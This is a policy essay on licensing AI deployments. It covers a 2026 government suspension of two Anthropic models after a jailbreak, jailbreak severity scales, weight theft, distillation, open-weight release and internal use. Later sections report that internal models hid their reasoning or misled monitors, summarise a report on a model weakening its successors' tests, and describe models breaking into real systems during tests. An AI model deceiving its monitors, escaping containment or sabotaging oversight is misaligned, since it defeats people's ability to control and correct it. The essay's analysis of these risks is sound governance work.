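On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed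 to keep these commitments.

### What the government feared

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and only some concern the jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in a June letter seen by Reuters, cited the danger that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Fox Business reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos.

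The government published no evidence for these claims. About a week after the order, members of Congress were still asking for an explanation, according to a news report on Rep. Liccardo's website. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed the assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for advanced models.

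Many security experts thought the order did more harm than good. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that by 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while attackers kept similar ones. CyberScoop notes that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, even though Daybreak offered similar help with finding and repairing weaknesses.

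Lawyers also questioned the order's legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that in three published opinions, the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power in June. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

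### What Anthropic found

Anthropic gave the government the uplift reply, arguing that other models could do the same work. Its staff gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses as Fable 5. Every model they tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as an extra precaution.

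This is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what somebody else could have obtained with the same technique on harder code, because a weak model can match a strong one on an easy task. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole of Linux, a very large operating system, and get back all its security bugs. Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn the demonstrations into fully automatic attacks. But neither Stamos nor Moussouris published a test of the technique's limits.

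Another critic, FAR.AI's chief, Gleave, doubts that developers should judge such cases at all. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic had a very large commercial interest in concluding that the breach was minor.

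*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the severity as unresolved. It also cites UK AI Security Institute results that complicate both sides' accounts. The institute's staff had made progress against Fable 5 within days, as the model's system card acknowledges, so Anthropic could not claim that nobody had got further than Amazon. But in April they had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours, and that model remained on sale throughout June.

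On the public evidence, the uplift reply seems correct for this technique, and the order was probably disproportionate to it. CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Fable 5 gave outsiders everything in Mythos 5. Comparing models cannot settle the separate suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos.

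### Grading a breach

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and the company had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Security experts have for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate ordinary software flaws. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar system for AI, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with companies in its programme for defenders. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

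| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | Widely available tools do as well | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

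Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting a language model. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the breach is level 0, "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a level of 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors can raise the result but can't lower it. For example, they can raise it if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

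Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, the breach would have scored high. The same output today would be rated level 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

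Every score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. An attack with a low score can still do serious damage. If anyone can now find a type of flaw, breaking into the tutor gives an attacker no new ability, but servers with that flaw are in more danger than before. The useful response is to repair the servers, and CNAS also recommends helping likely targets defend themselves.

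The June jailbreak would score high on such a scale for ease and discoverability, because the technique was simple and newspapers described it within days. Its overall level therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain. By Anthropic's test results, the gain is zero and the breach is at level 0. If officials were right that the technique gave access to all of Mythos 5's abilities, the breach would be at or near level 4. With a common scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about this one fact, but someone without a stake in the answer would still have had to run the tests.

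CNAS proposes giving CAISI and the National Security Agency a standing duty to take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. The CNAS scheme also has four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's. The other, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long series of steps. Depth would be a good addition to Anthropic's scheme, because a jailbreak that gets single answers is much less useful to an attacker than one that keeps an agent working through a whole attack.

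Adding up the scores on the four axes can hide important differences. If each axis ran from 0 to 4, a method that is barely useful but broad, easy and public could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A method that is expert-level, broad and easy but known only to one gang could also score 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13. The gang's method seems much more dangerous, so an assessor would have to raise its level by hand.

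The baseline matters even more for a licence. If assessors score breaches against whatever an attacker could get by jailbreaking other services, one careless company lowers the score of everyone else's breaches. For licensing, assessors should instead compare with what people can get without a jailbreak, including from open-weight models, because the regulator can order the careless company to repair its service too. Anthropic's case in June may well have passed this stricter test, since its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that other public models needed no bypass to find the weaknesses the company had reviewed.

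Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system, which considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

Both proposals concern attackers, so a licence needs another measure for harm to the people a service is supposed to help. If a doctor gets the prescribing assistant to suggest a child's chemotherapy dose, no attacker gains anything and the breach is at level 0, but a wrong dose could kill the child.

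### When to fix, suspend or withdraw

A regulator could attach duties to the levels. At level 0, the operator might only have to record the finding, because repairs can make a model less useful. Fable 5's new classifier blocks Amazon's jailbreak, so Moussouris was too pessimistic about the repair itself in thinking that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. But the classifier also interrupts more harmless programming, which is a real drawback if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing.

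At levels 1 and 2, the operator should have to repair the fault by a date the regulator sets. At level 3, the operator should also switch off the affected function or restrict it to verified users until the repair passes an independent test. CNAS lists similar steps, from patching the jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. The whole deployment should be suspended at level 4, and in any case where criminals are already using the jailbreak to do serious harm. Anthropic has promised to start preliminary countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, such as an attack in progress on power grids or banks, and a licence could make this mandatory.

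The harm from a breach depends on how long it stays open as well as on its level. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, a level 2 breach that stays open for 90 days does about as much harm as a level 3 breach that stays open for 18. An operator that can't say when it will repair a breach should therefore face suspension at a lower level than one that expects to repair it the same day.

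Licence withdrawal should depend mainly on the operator's conduct. Good grounds would be hiding a breach, weakening a safeguard without approval, or repeatedly missing repair deadlines. A single jailbreak is a poor reason, because no developer knows how to prevent them all. Anthropic argued in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything new, which is probably only a slight exaggeration. But if repeated tests show that a deployment can't stay within its declared use, the regulator has grounds to withdraw the licence even from an honest operator, because the licence application was wrong.

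The June order also shows procedural faults to avoid. Anthropic received no specific written account of the security concern. Kessler told the House committee that such letters, unlike export licences, don't need formal sign-off from other departments. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

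An emergency sometimes calls for action before all the evidence is available. The regulator could have the power to suspend a deployment at once, provided that it gives written reasons and the order lapses after, say, 72 hours unless independent testers have reproduced the breach. The operator should also be able to appeal.

A suspension order has to set restrictions that the operator can enforce. Stanciuc explained in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) that a nationality rule was impractical on a shared cloud service. If the regulator had asked in advance which groups of users Anthropic could separate, it might have learned that the company could suspend new accounts or certain functions within minutes.

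### One breach and the other deployments

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote for its clients, lists internal tools, sales platforms, autonomous agents and software that automatically switches to the newest model as places where a suspended model might be in use. Companies with no foreign staff lost their service too. If one breach suspended every deployment with the same weights, a jailbreak of a school's AI tutor would shut down the prescribing assistant in every hospital, even though the hospitals could have done nothing to prevent it.

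Such a rule would give the developer a strong reason to supervise its customers. But it would also let anyone disrupt hospitals by attacking the most vulnerable service that uses the same model. It makes more sense to suspend deployments according to what failed.

If a thief has stolen a doctor's login or the security firm has set up its gateway badly, the fault is limited to one deployment, and only that one needs to stop. If a jailbreak gets past a classifier that many services share, the regulator should look at all of those services. It could leave the prescribing assistant running if doctors can only fill in a form, and pause the tutor if pupils could use the same jailbreak. If the fault lies in the model, for example because it has learned to get around external controls, every deployment that uses those weights is in doubt. Even then, a deployment may be safe to continue if the model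 has no tools and a person checks everything it produces.

The June order fits this scheme badly if its purpose was to deal with the jailbreak. The technique bypassed safeguards specific to Fable 5. Mythos 5 didn't have those cybersecurity safeguards, and its users were permitted to do far more than Amazon's researchers had managed, so the technique gave them nothing. The government seems to have partly accepted this, since it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed offline. Suspending Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials really believed that a group linked to China had gained access to it. That would have been a failure of access control, which repairing Fable 5's classifier would not have fixed.

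Nobody will know in the first few hours after a breach which kind of failure has occurred. The regulator can prepare by keeping a register that lists each deployment's model version, classifier, fallback model and tools, and whether users can type freely. It could then pause the services most like the breached one while testers investigate, and let them resume as the cause becomes clear.

Licence holders need to prepare as well. Greenberg Traurig warns that a replacement model may need its own validation before a company switches to it, so the hospital should either test a second model in advance or be ready to return to ordinary prescribing. After a year of signing the assistant's drafts, doctors will be slower at writing prescriptions themselves, and the hospital may need more of them on duty the day it switches back.

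## Stolen, copied and openly released models

A regulator can suspend a deployment only if it knows who is running the model and can make them stop. It usually can't identify or stop a thief. Someone who has stolen the weights never applied for a licence, so there is no licence to withdraw. The prescribing assistant's form, drug list and logs stay on the hospital's systems, and the thief can connect the bare model to anything.

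A stolen model keeps what its developer trained into it, including a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a fairly modest amount of training can remove the refusals while leaving most of the abilities intact.

The thief also avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimated that running a leading model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would still need the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

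The risk of theft begins as soon as a model is trained, whatever its declared use. Suppose the company in the running example had applied only for the school tutor's licence. Its servers would still hold a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks, and a thief could use it for that.

### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of how well developers protect weights uses a scale from the RAND report, which draws on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack. The RAND report estimates which of these would be feasible for attackers of five strengths, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. It then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably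 stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

The wording for SL5, the highest level, is weaker than the table suggests. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations, which does not guarantee that it would.

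Leading models take up terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. A two-terabyte file takes about 44 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second and about six months at one megabit per second, which gives the company longer to notice. But the limit doesn't help if copies exist elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

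### How well developers guard their weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter security standard that the company first applied to Claude Opus 4. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company adds that it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

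The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, meaning they could probably stop a criminal gang, but not a state that made the theft a priority. This is one writer's estimate from mostly public information, and companies have reasons not to publish the details that would settle it.

Companies may be unable to reach SL5 on their own. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy cites RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. Researchers have since published a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* intended for data centres that build frontier models. One strong measure is to run models on networks with no outside connection. In May, Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much this isolation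 would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less work on the matching physical security.

The known leaks of leading models' weights did not require a state attacker. RAND counted one certain case and arguably a second, both involving people who had been given access. The first was Meta's LLaMa. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, which said in early 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A model can therefore leak from a customer's copy even if the developer's own servers are secure.

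The incidents at Anthropic in 2026 were less serious because outsiders used models but did not copy them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's account. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, so Anthropic was able to cut off the access, which it did within 90 minutes of learning of it.

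A competitor or foreign state might also steal the methods for building a model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to these methods and finds them harder to protect than weights. They are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. The recipient still has to pay for training, but gets a model without the original developer's safeguards.

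### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers and use the grades in training. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that the technique is legitimate. Developers object to competitors who use it through false accounts and against their terms.

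Just Security summarises figures Anthropic has published on campaigns to copy Claude, which it attributes to three Chinese companies. MiniMax ran the largest, with more than 13 million exchanges aimed mainly at coding by AI agents. Moonshot AI concentrated on reasoning and the use of tools, and DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader. The companies bought access from resellers who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

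Distillation is hard to spot partly because a copier can spread its exchanges over many accounts. If it spreads 13 million exchanges evenly over 20,000 accounts, each account has 650, about as many as a keen user might have in a month.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to eSecurity Planet, the campaigns had involved millions of requests and billions of tokens since late 2024 and targeted models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, but the published totals don't establish that. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens cannot replace the main stage of training. They could still be very valuable later, when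 a developer teaches a model to reason and use tools, because good examples of these skills are scarce.

A distilled copy of a model may lack the original's safeguards. The copier can leave refusals out of the training examples, and training on the original's answers doesn't reproduce the classifiers around it. Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for Fable 5's distillation classifier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only one misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was illicit distillation.

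Unlike the risk of weight theft, the risk of distillation depends a good deal on the declared use. The prescribing assistant accepts only named doctors and produces at most 400 drafts a day, so collecting 13 million exchanges from it would take 89 years and yield a model that drafts blood-pressure prescriptions. The tutor reveals more because it holds open conversations, and the security-testing tool might reveal the most because its logs show a strong model working through a long technical task. Verified users and volume limits are therefore useful licence conditions, but a copier will usually prefer the developer's general service, if there is one, to any of these deployments.

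### When the developer publishes the weights

Some developers release their models' weights openly. This lets researchers study the models and small companies build on them without paying a supplier, but it also gives criminals what they would otherwise have to steal. RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public.

Open release doesn't prevent a regulator from licensing deployments. A hospital could download an open-weight model, run it on its own servers and apply for a licence to draft prescriptions. The regulator would ask the same questions about doses, doctors and kidney tests as before. The licence would work better in one respect, because nobody could withdraw or silently update the version that the regulator had tested. Patients' records could also stay inside the hospital.

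Anyone can download an openly released model, so a regulator has no list of the people operating it. It could require every operator to hold a licence, but those who intend harm won't apply. It could instead focus on the companies that run open models for others, since the largest models need expensive servers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Licensing these companies would not cover people who run models on their own hardware, and a smaller model may need only a good desktop computer.

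Another option is to rely on the terms that developers attach to their weights. These are private copyright licences, separate from a regulator's permission, and some come with an acceptable use policy that forbids uses such as building weapons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy in their documentation, while 61.4% carried permissive open-source licences, which let people use, change and pass on the model for nearly any purpose.

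Even where a use policy exists, it may not bind the person using the model. A contract normally requires agreement, and US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and may never have seen. A permissive licence can also contradict the policy. The Apache 2.0 licence, the most common in the sample, grants broad rights and doesn't require users to accept anything, so a separate policy forbidding certain uses has little legal force. Alibaba's Qwen models, about a fifth of the sample, mostly have this licence, and their pages don't mention the company's usage policy.

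Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it protects works by human authors and software computes the weights. Courts haven't settled this. License terms also tend to get lost as people retrain models and post the results under new names, so later users may never learn that the original developer had forbidden anything. The developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so even a legally valid policy would mostly go unenforced.

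Chae and colleagues propose writing use policies into licences designed for AI models, asking users for consent at download, and having websites remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These changes would help careful companies know what they may do, but would hardly affect criminals, who are already willing to break stronger rules than a copyright licence. If a model is too dangerous for criminals to have, the only effective control is to stop its developer from publishing the weights.

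### Free speech and permission to publish

In the United States, a rule requiring permission to publish weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it occurs. In July 2026, talk of limiting open-weight models prompted an industry letter against such limits. Anthropic didn't sign it, though it said it opposed a ban. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban whatever makes such models good.

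The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. The government told Daniel Bernstein he needed a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and this requirement in practice restricted publishing it. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein but limited its ruling to source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas, and didn't extend it to the version of a program that only a machine reads. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the case isn't binding precedent, but infers from it that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and not its weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) agrees that weights, which people don't read to learn what the developer thinks, function mainly as instructions to a machine.

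An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models differ from other software because they are made out of expression and model it. It says courts should therefore treat them as pure speech and apply strict scrutiny, which a restriction survives only if it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's answers are hard to describe as one person communicating with another, because the chatbot may name a favourite Beatle that nobody at the company would choose. But the essay doesn't conclude that weights and outputs have no First Amendment protection.

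Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger about weights, because something made from speech isn't necessarily a statement itself. A regulator still shouldn't count on a court agreeing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime because the question is unsettled. Mark and Scher think a system for approving releases would probably survive a First Amendment challenge as an administrative prior restraint, which is a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court review the decision promptly.

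Those safeguards suit films better than model weights. A court can still stop further screenings of a film shown after the censor missed its deadline, but no ruling can recover weights that a developer published after the regulator missed its deadline. A law could allow a short extension, with a judge's approval, when testers have found a specific danger.

Free-speech arguments may also create legal problems for licences that do not restrict the weights. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including an AI system, and that developers' choices about training and guardrails resemble an editor's choices. Most of this argument concerns what models tell people. If the regulator refused to let a private company's tutor discuss medicine, the company could object that the state was deciding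 what its product may tell pupils. The limit on the prescribing assistant would be easier to defend, because sending a prescription to a pharmacy is an act as well as a message.

### Making security a condition of the licence

Supporters of deployment licences can reply that licence conditions can easily cover theft. The regulator could refuse to license the school tutor unless the company secures the weights to, say, SL3, and withdraw the licence if an inspection finds them badly guarded.

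This would give a company that wants to sell its model a good reason to invest in security. But the condition has very little to do with the tutor. If the regulator has licensed 500 uses of the model, the same condition appears in all 500 licences and concerns the same servers. The condition also doesn't apply between the end of training and the first licence. A company could escape it by giving up its licences and keeping the weights. Nor would it apply to a company that never sought a licence because it wanted the model only for its own research.

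To close those gaps, the regulator would have to make the duty last for as long as anyone holds the model. The duty would then be a model-level rule in substance, even if it still appeared in the tutor's licence. Some proposals already include model-level rules. A June policy framework from Anthropic (2026) defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a covered model, and counts theft of the weights as a critical safety incident. Because the definition includes storage, it covers risk from a model that nobody is using.

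A deployment licence should include a security condition when the applicant will hold its own copy of the model. Suppose a developer lets 20 hospitals run its closed model on their own servers, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of losing the weights. The chance that at least one hospital loses them in a given year is about 18%. A regulator could reasonably insist that the hospitals use the model over a secure connection instead. This risk depends on the particular deployment, and Mistral's experience with its early customer suggests it is worth considering.

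### If open models will catch up anyway

Another reply is that guarding weights achieves little, because anyone can download a model that is nearly as good a few months later. Truth on the Market describes open models that trail the leaders but get "pretty much on par" within a few quarters. If this is right, stealing a model only gives the thief similar capabilities a few quarters sooner.

Stealing a closed model gives little uplift for abilities that open models already have. In September 2026, Anthropic published results on simulated intelligence and weapons development tasks. The open-weight models it tested typically performed between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class models, and were often still capable enough to cause concern. Anthropic competes with the developers of open models, but these results do little to support the case for keeping its own models secret.

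However, they also show a gap at the top, where theft matters most. Comparisons of released models probably understate this gap, because a thief could take a model that its developer hasn't released. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and dangerous models probably run only inside the companies that develop them. Some of these are research versions that haven't been trained to refuse requests, so a thief wouldn't have to remove the refusals.

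A lag of a few months can also be valuable, because defenders with early access to a model that finds software flaws can use the time to repair them. This was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Defenders lose that advantage if a thief gets the model on the first day.

The same lag also leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new pace, a model eight months behind the leader has a quarter of the leader's measured capability, rather than half.

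The reply is also partly circular, because a regulator who decided against protection on the grounds that the lag is short could help keep it short. If the US agencies are right about distillation, some open models are close behind because their developers copied closed ones, so better protection against copying might lengthen the lag.

The argument works best for one ability at a time. If testers find that freely available models match a closed model at, say, writing phishing emails, the regulator can stop counting that ability as a reason to guard the weights. It would need separate tests for finding software flaws or designing viruses, and would have to repeat all the tests whenever a developer trained a stronger model.

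## The developer's own use before and without release

Suppose the company in the running example finishes training a stronger model in March and applies for its first deployment licence in September. During those six months, only the company's staff use the model. They test it, have it write code and run experiments, and may use it to help build its successor. If a company needs a licence only to give outsiders access, none of this requires one, even though the model is the company's strongest and its safeguards may be unfinished.

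Developers use some models only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers a risk report in which Anthropic discussed an unreleased system it called Model 2. Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for coding, agent tasks and producing data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. A licence triggered by release would never apply to such a model, however heavily the company used it.

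### The worry about closed doors

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the premise that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them. Those companies have a strong reason to use these systems for AI research, because each one can help build a better successor.

The report describes two ways this could go badly. A system with aims its developers didn't intend might influence the training of its successors, for example by weakening the tests they must pass, before anyone outside knew it existed. Or insiders might gain a great deal of power, as Howard feared, without anyone else seeing how they used the system.

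Customers provide a check on ordinary products because they notice faults and complain in public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use has no equivalent check. It also says internal use tends to differ from a public service in three ways: the company may configure the model differently, give it privileged access to its own systems, and use it for higher-stakes work. For example, an internal coding agent might be able to edit the software that trains the next chatbot, which a public chatbot usually can't do.

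Apollo's April 2025 report was mostly an argument about what could happen, and it acknowledges how little outsiders knew about companies' internal use. Much more evidence came out in 2026. It is fairly good on how much AI speeds up research and how well companies contain their models, but it gives little indication of whether either of Apollo's two outcomes is close.

### What METR found at Anthropic

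In August 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, begin an eleven-week examination of its internal data. The researchers also interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests with checkable answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold estimate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and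 guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

The evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes partly from models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are included. A regulator who examined only released models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

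Faster research is not itself a harm, and the acceleration may not extend to messier work that nobody can grade automatically. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

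If a licence is triggered by release, the acceleration makes the same delay matter more. At twice the old pace, six months of internal use covers as much progress as a year did before. The gap between the model the regulator has examined and the one the company is running would double, even if the company kept the same release schedule.

METR's access also depended on Anthropic, which could refuse requests and remove non-public material from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement of evidence they can't check.

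### Models too dangerous to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates and said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models, they said, hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

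Public results support the claim about power. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The claims about control are harder to assess because the sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results. Employees who work with these models are probably the best witnesses available, but "difficult to contain" could mean anything from a model that probes its test environment to one that repeatedly gets out.

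Staff at both companies were also debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. A licence triggered by release would then never cover the models that most worried their own developers. A demanding licence could even encourage companies to keep models internal. If approval takes a year and internal use needs none, a company can start earning money from a model immediately by using it for its own research. An Anthropic spokesperson rightly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good reason to consider the risks of a model even if its developer decides not to release it.

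### Tests that reached strangers

Internal use can affect people outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among those that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected to the open internet. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with the released versions.

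These cases are mainly evidence of bad containment, since Claude had been told its targets were simulated. They are also evidence of slow detection. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while preparing records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, but one went unnoticed for about seven months.

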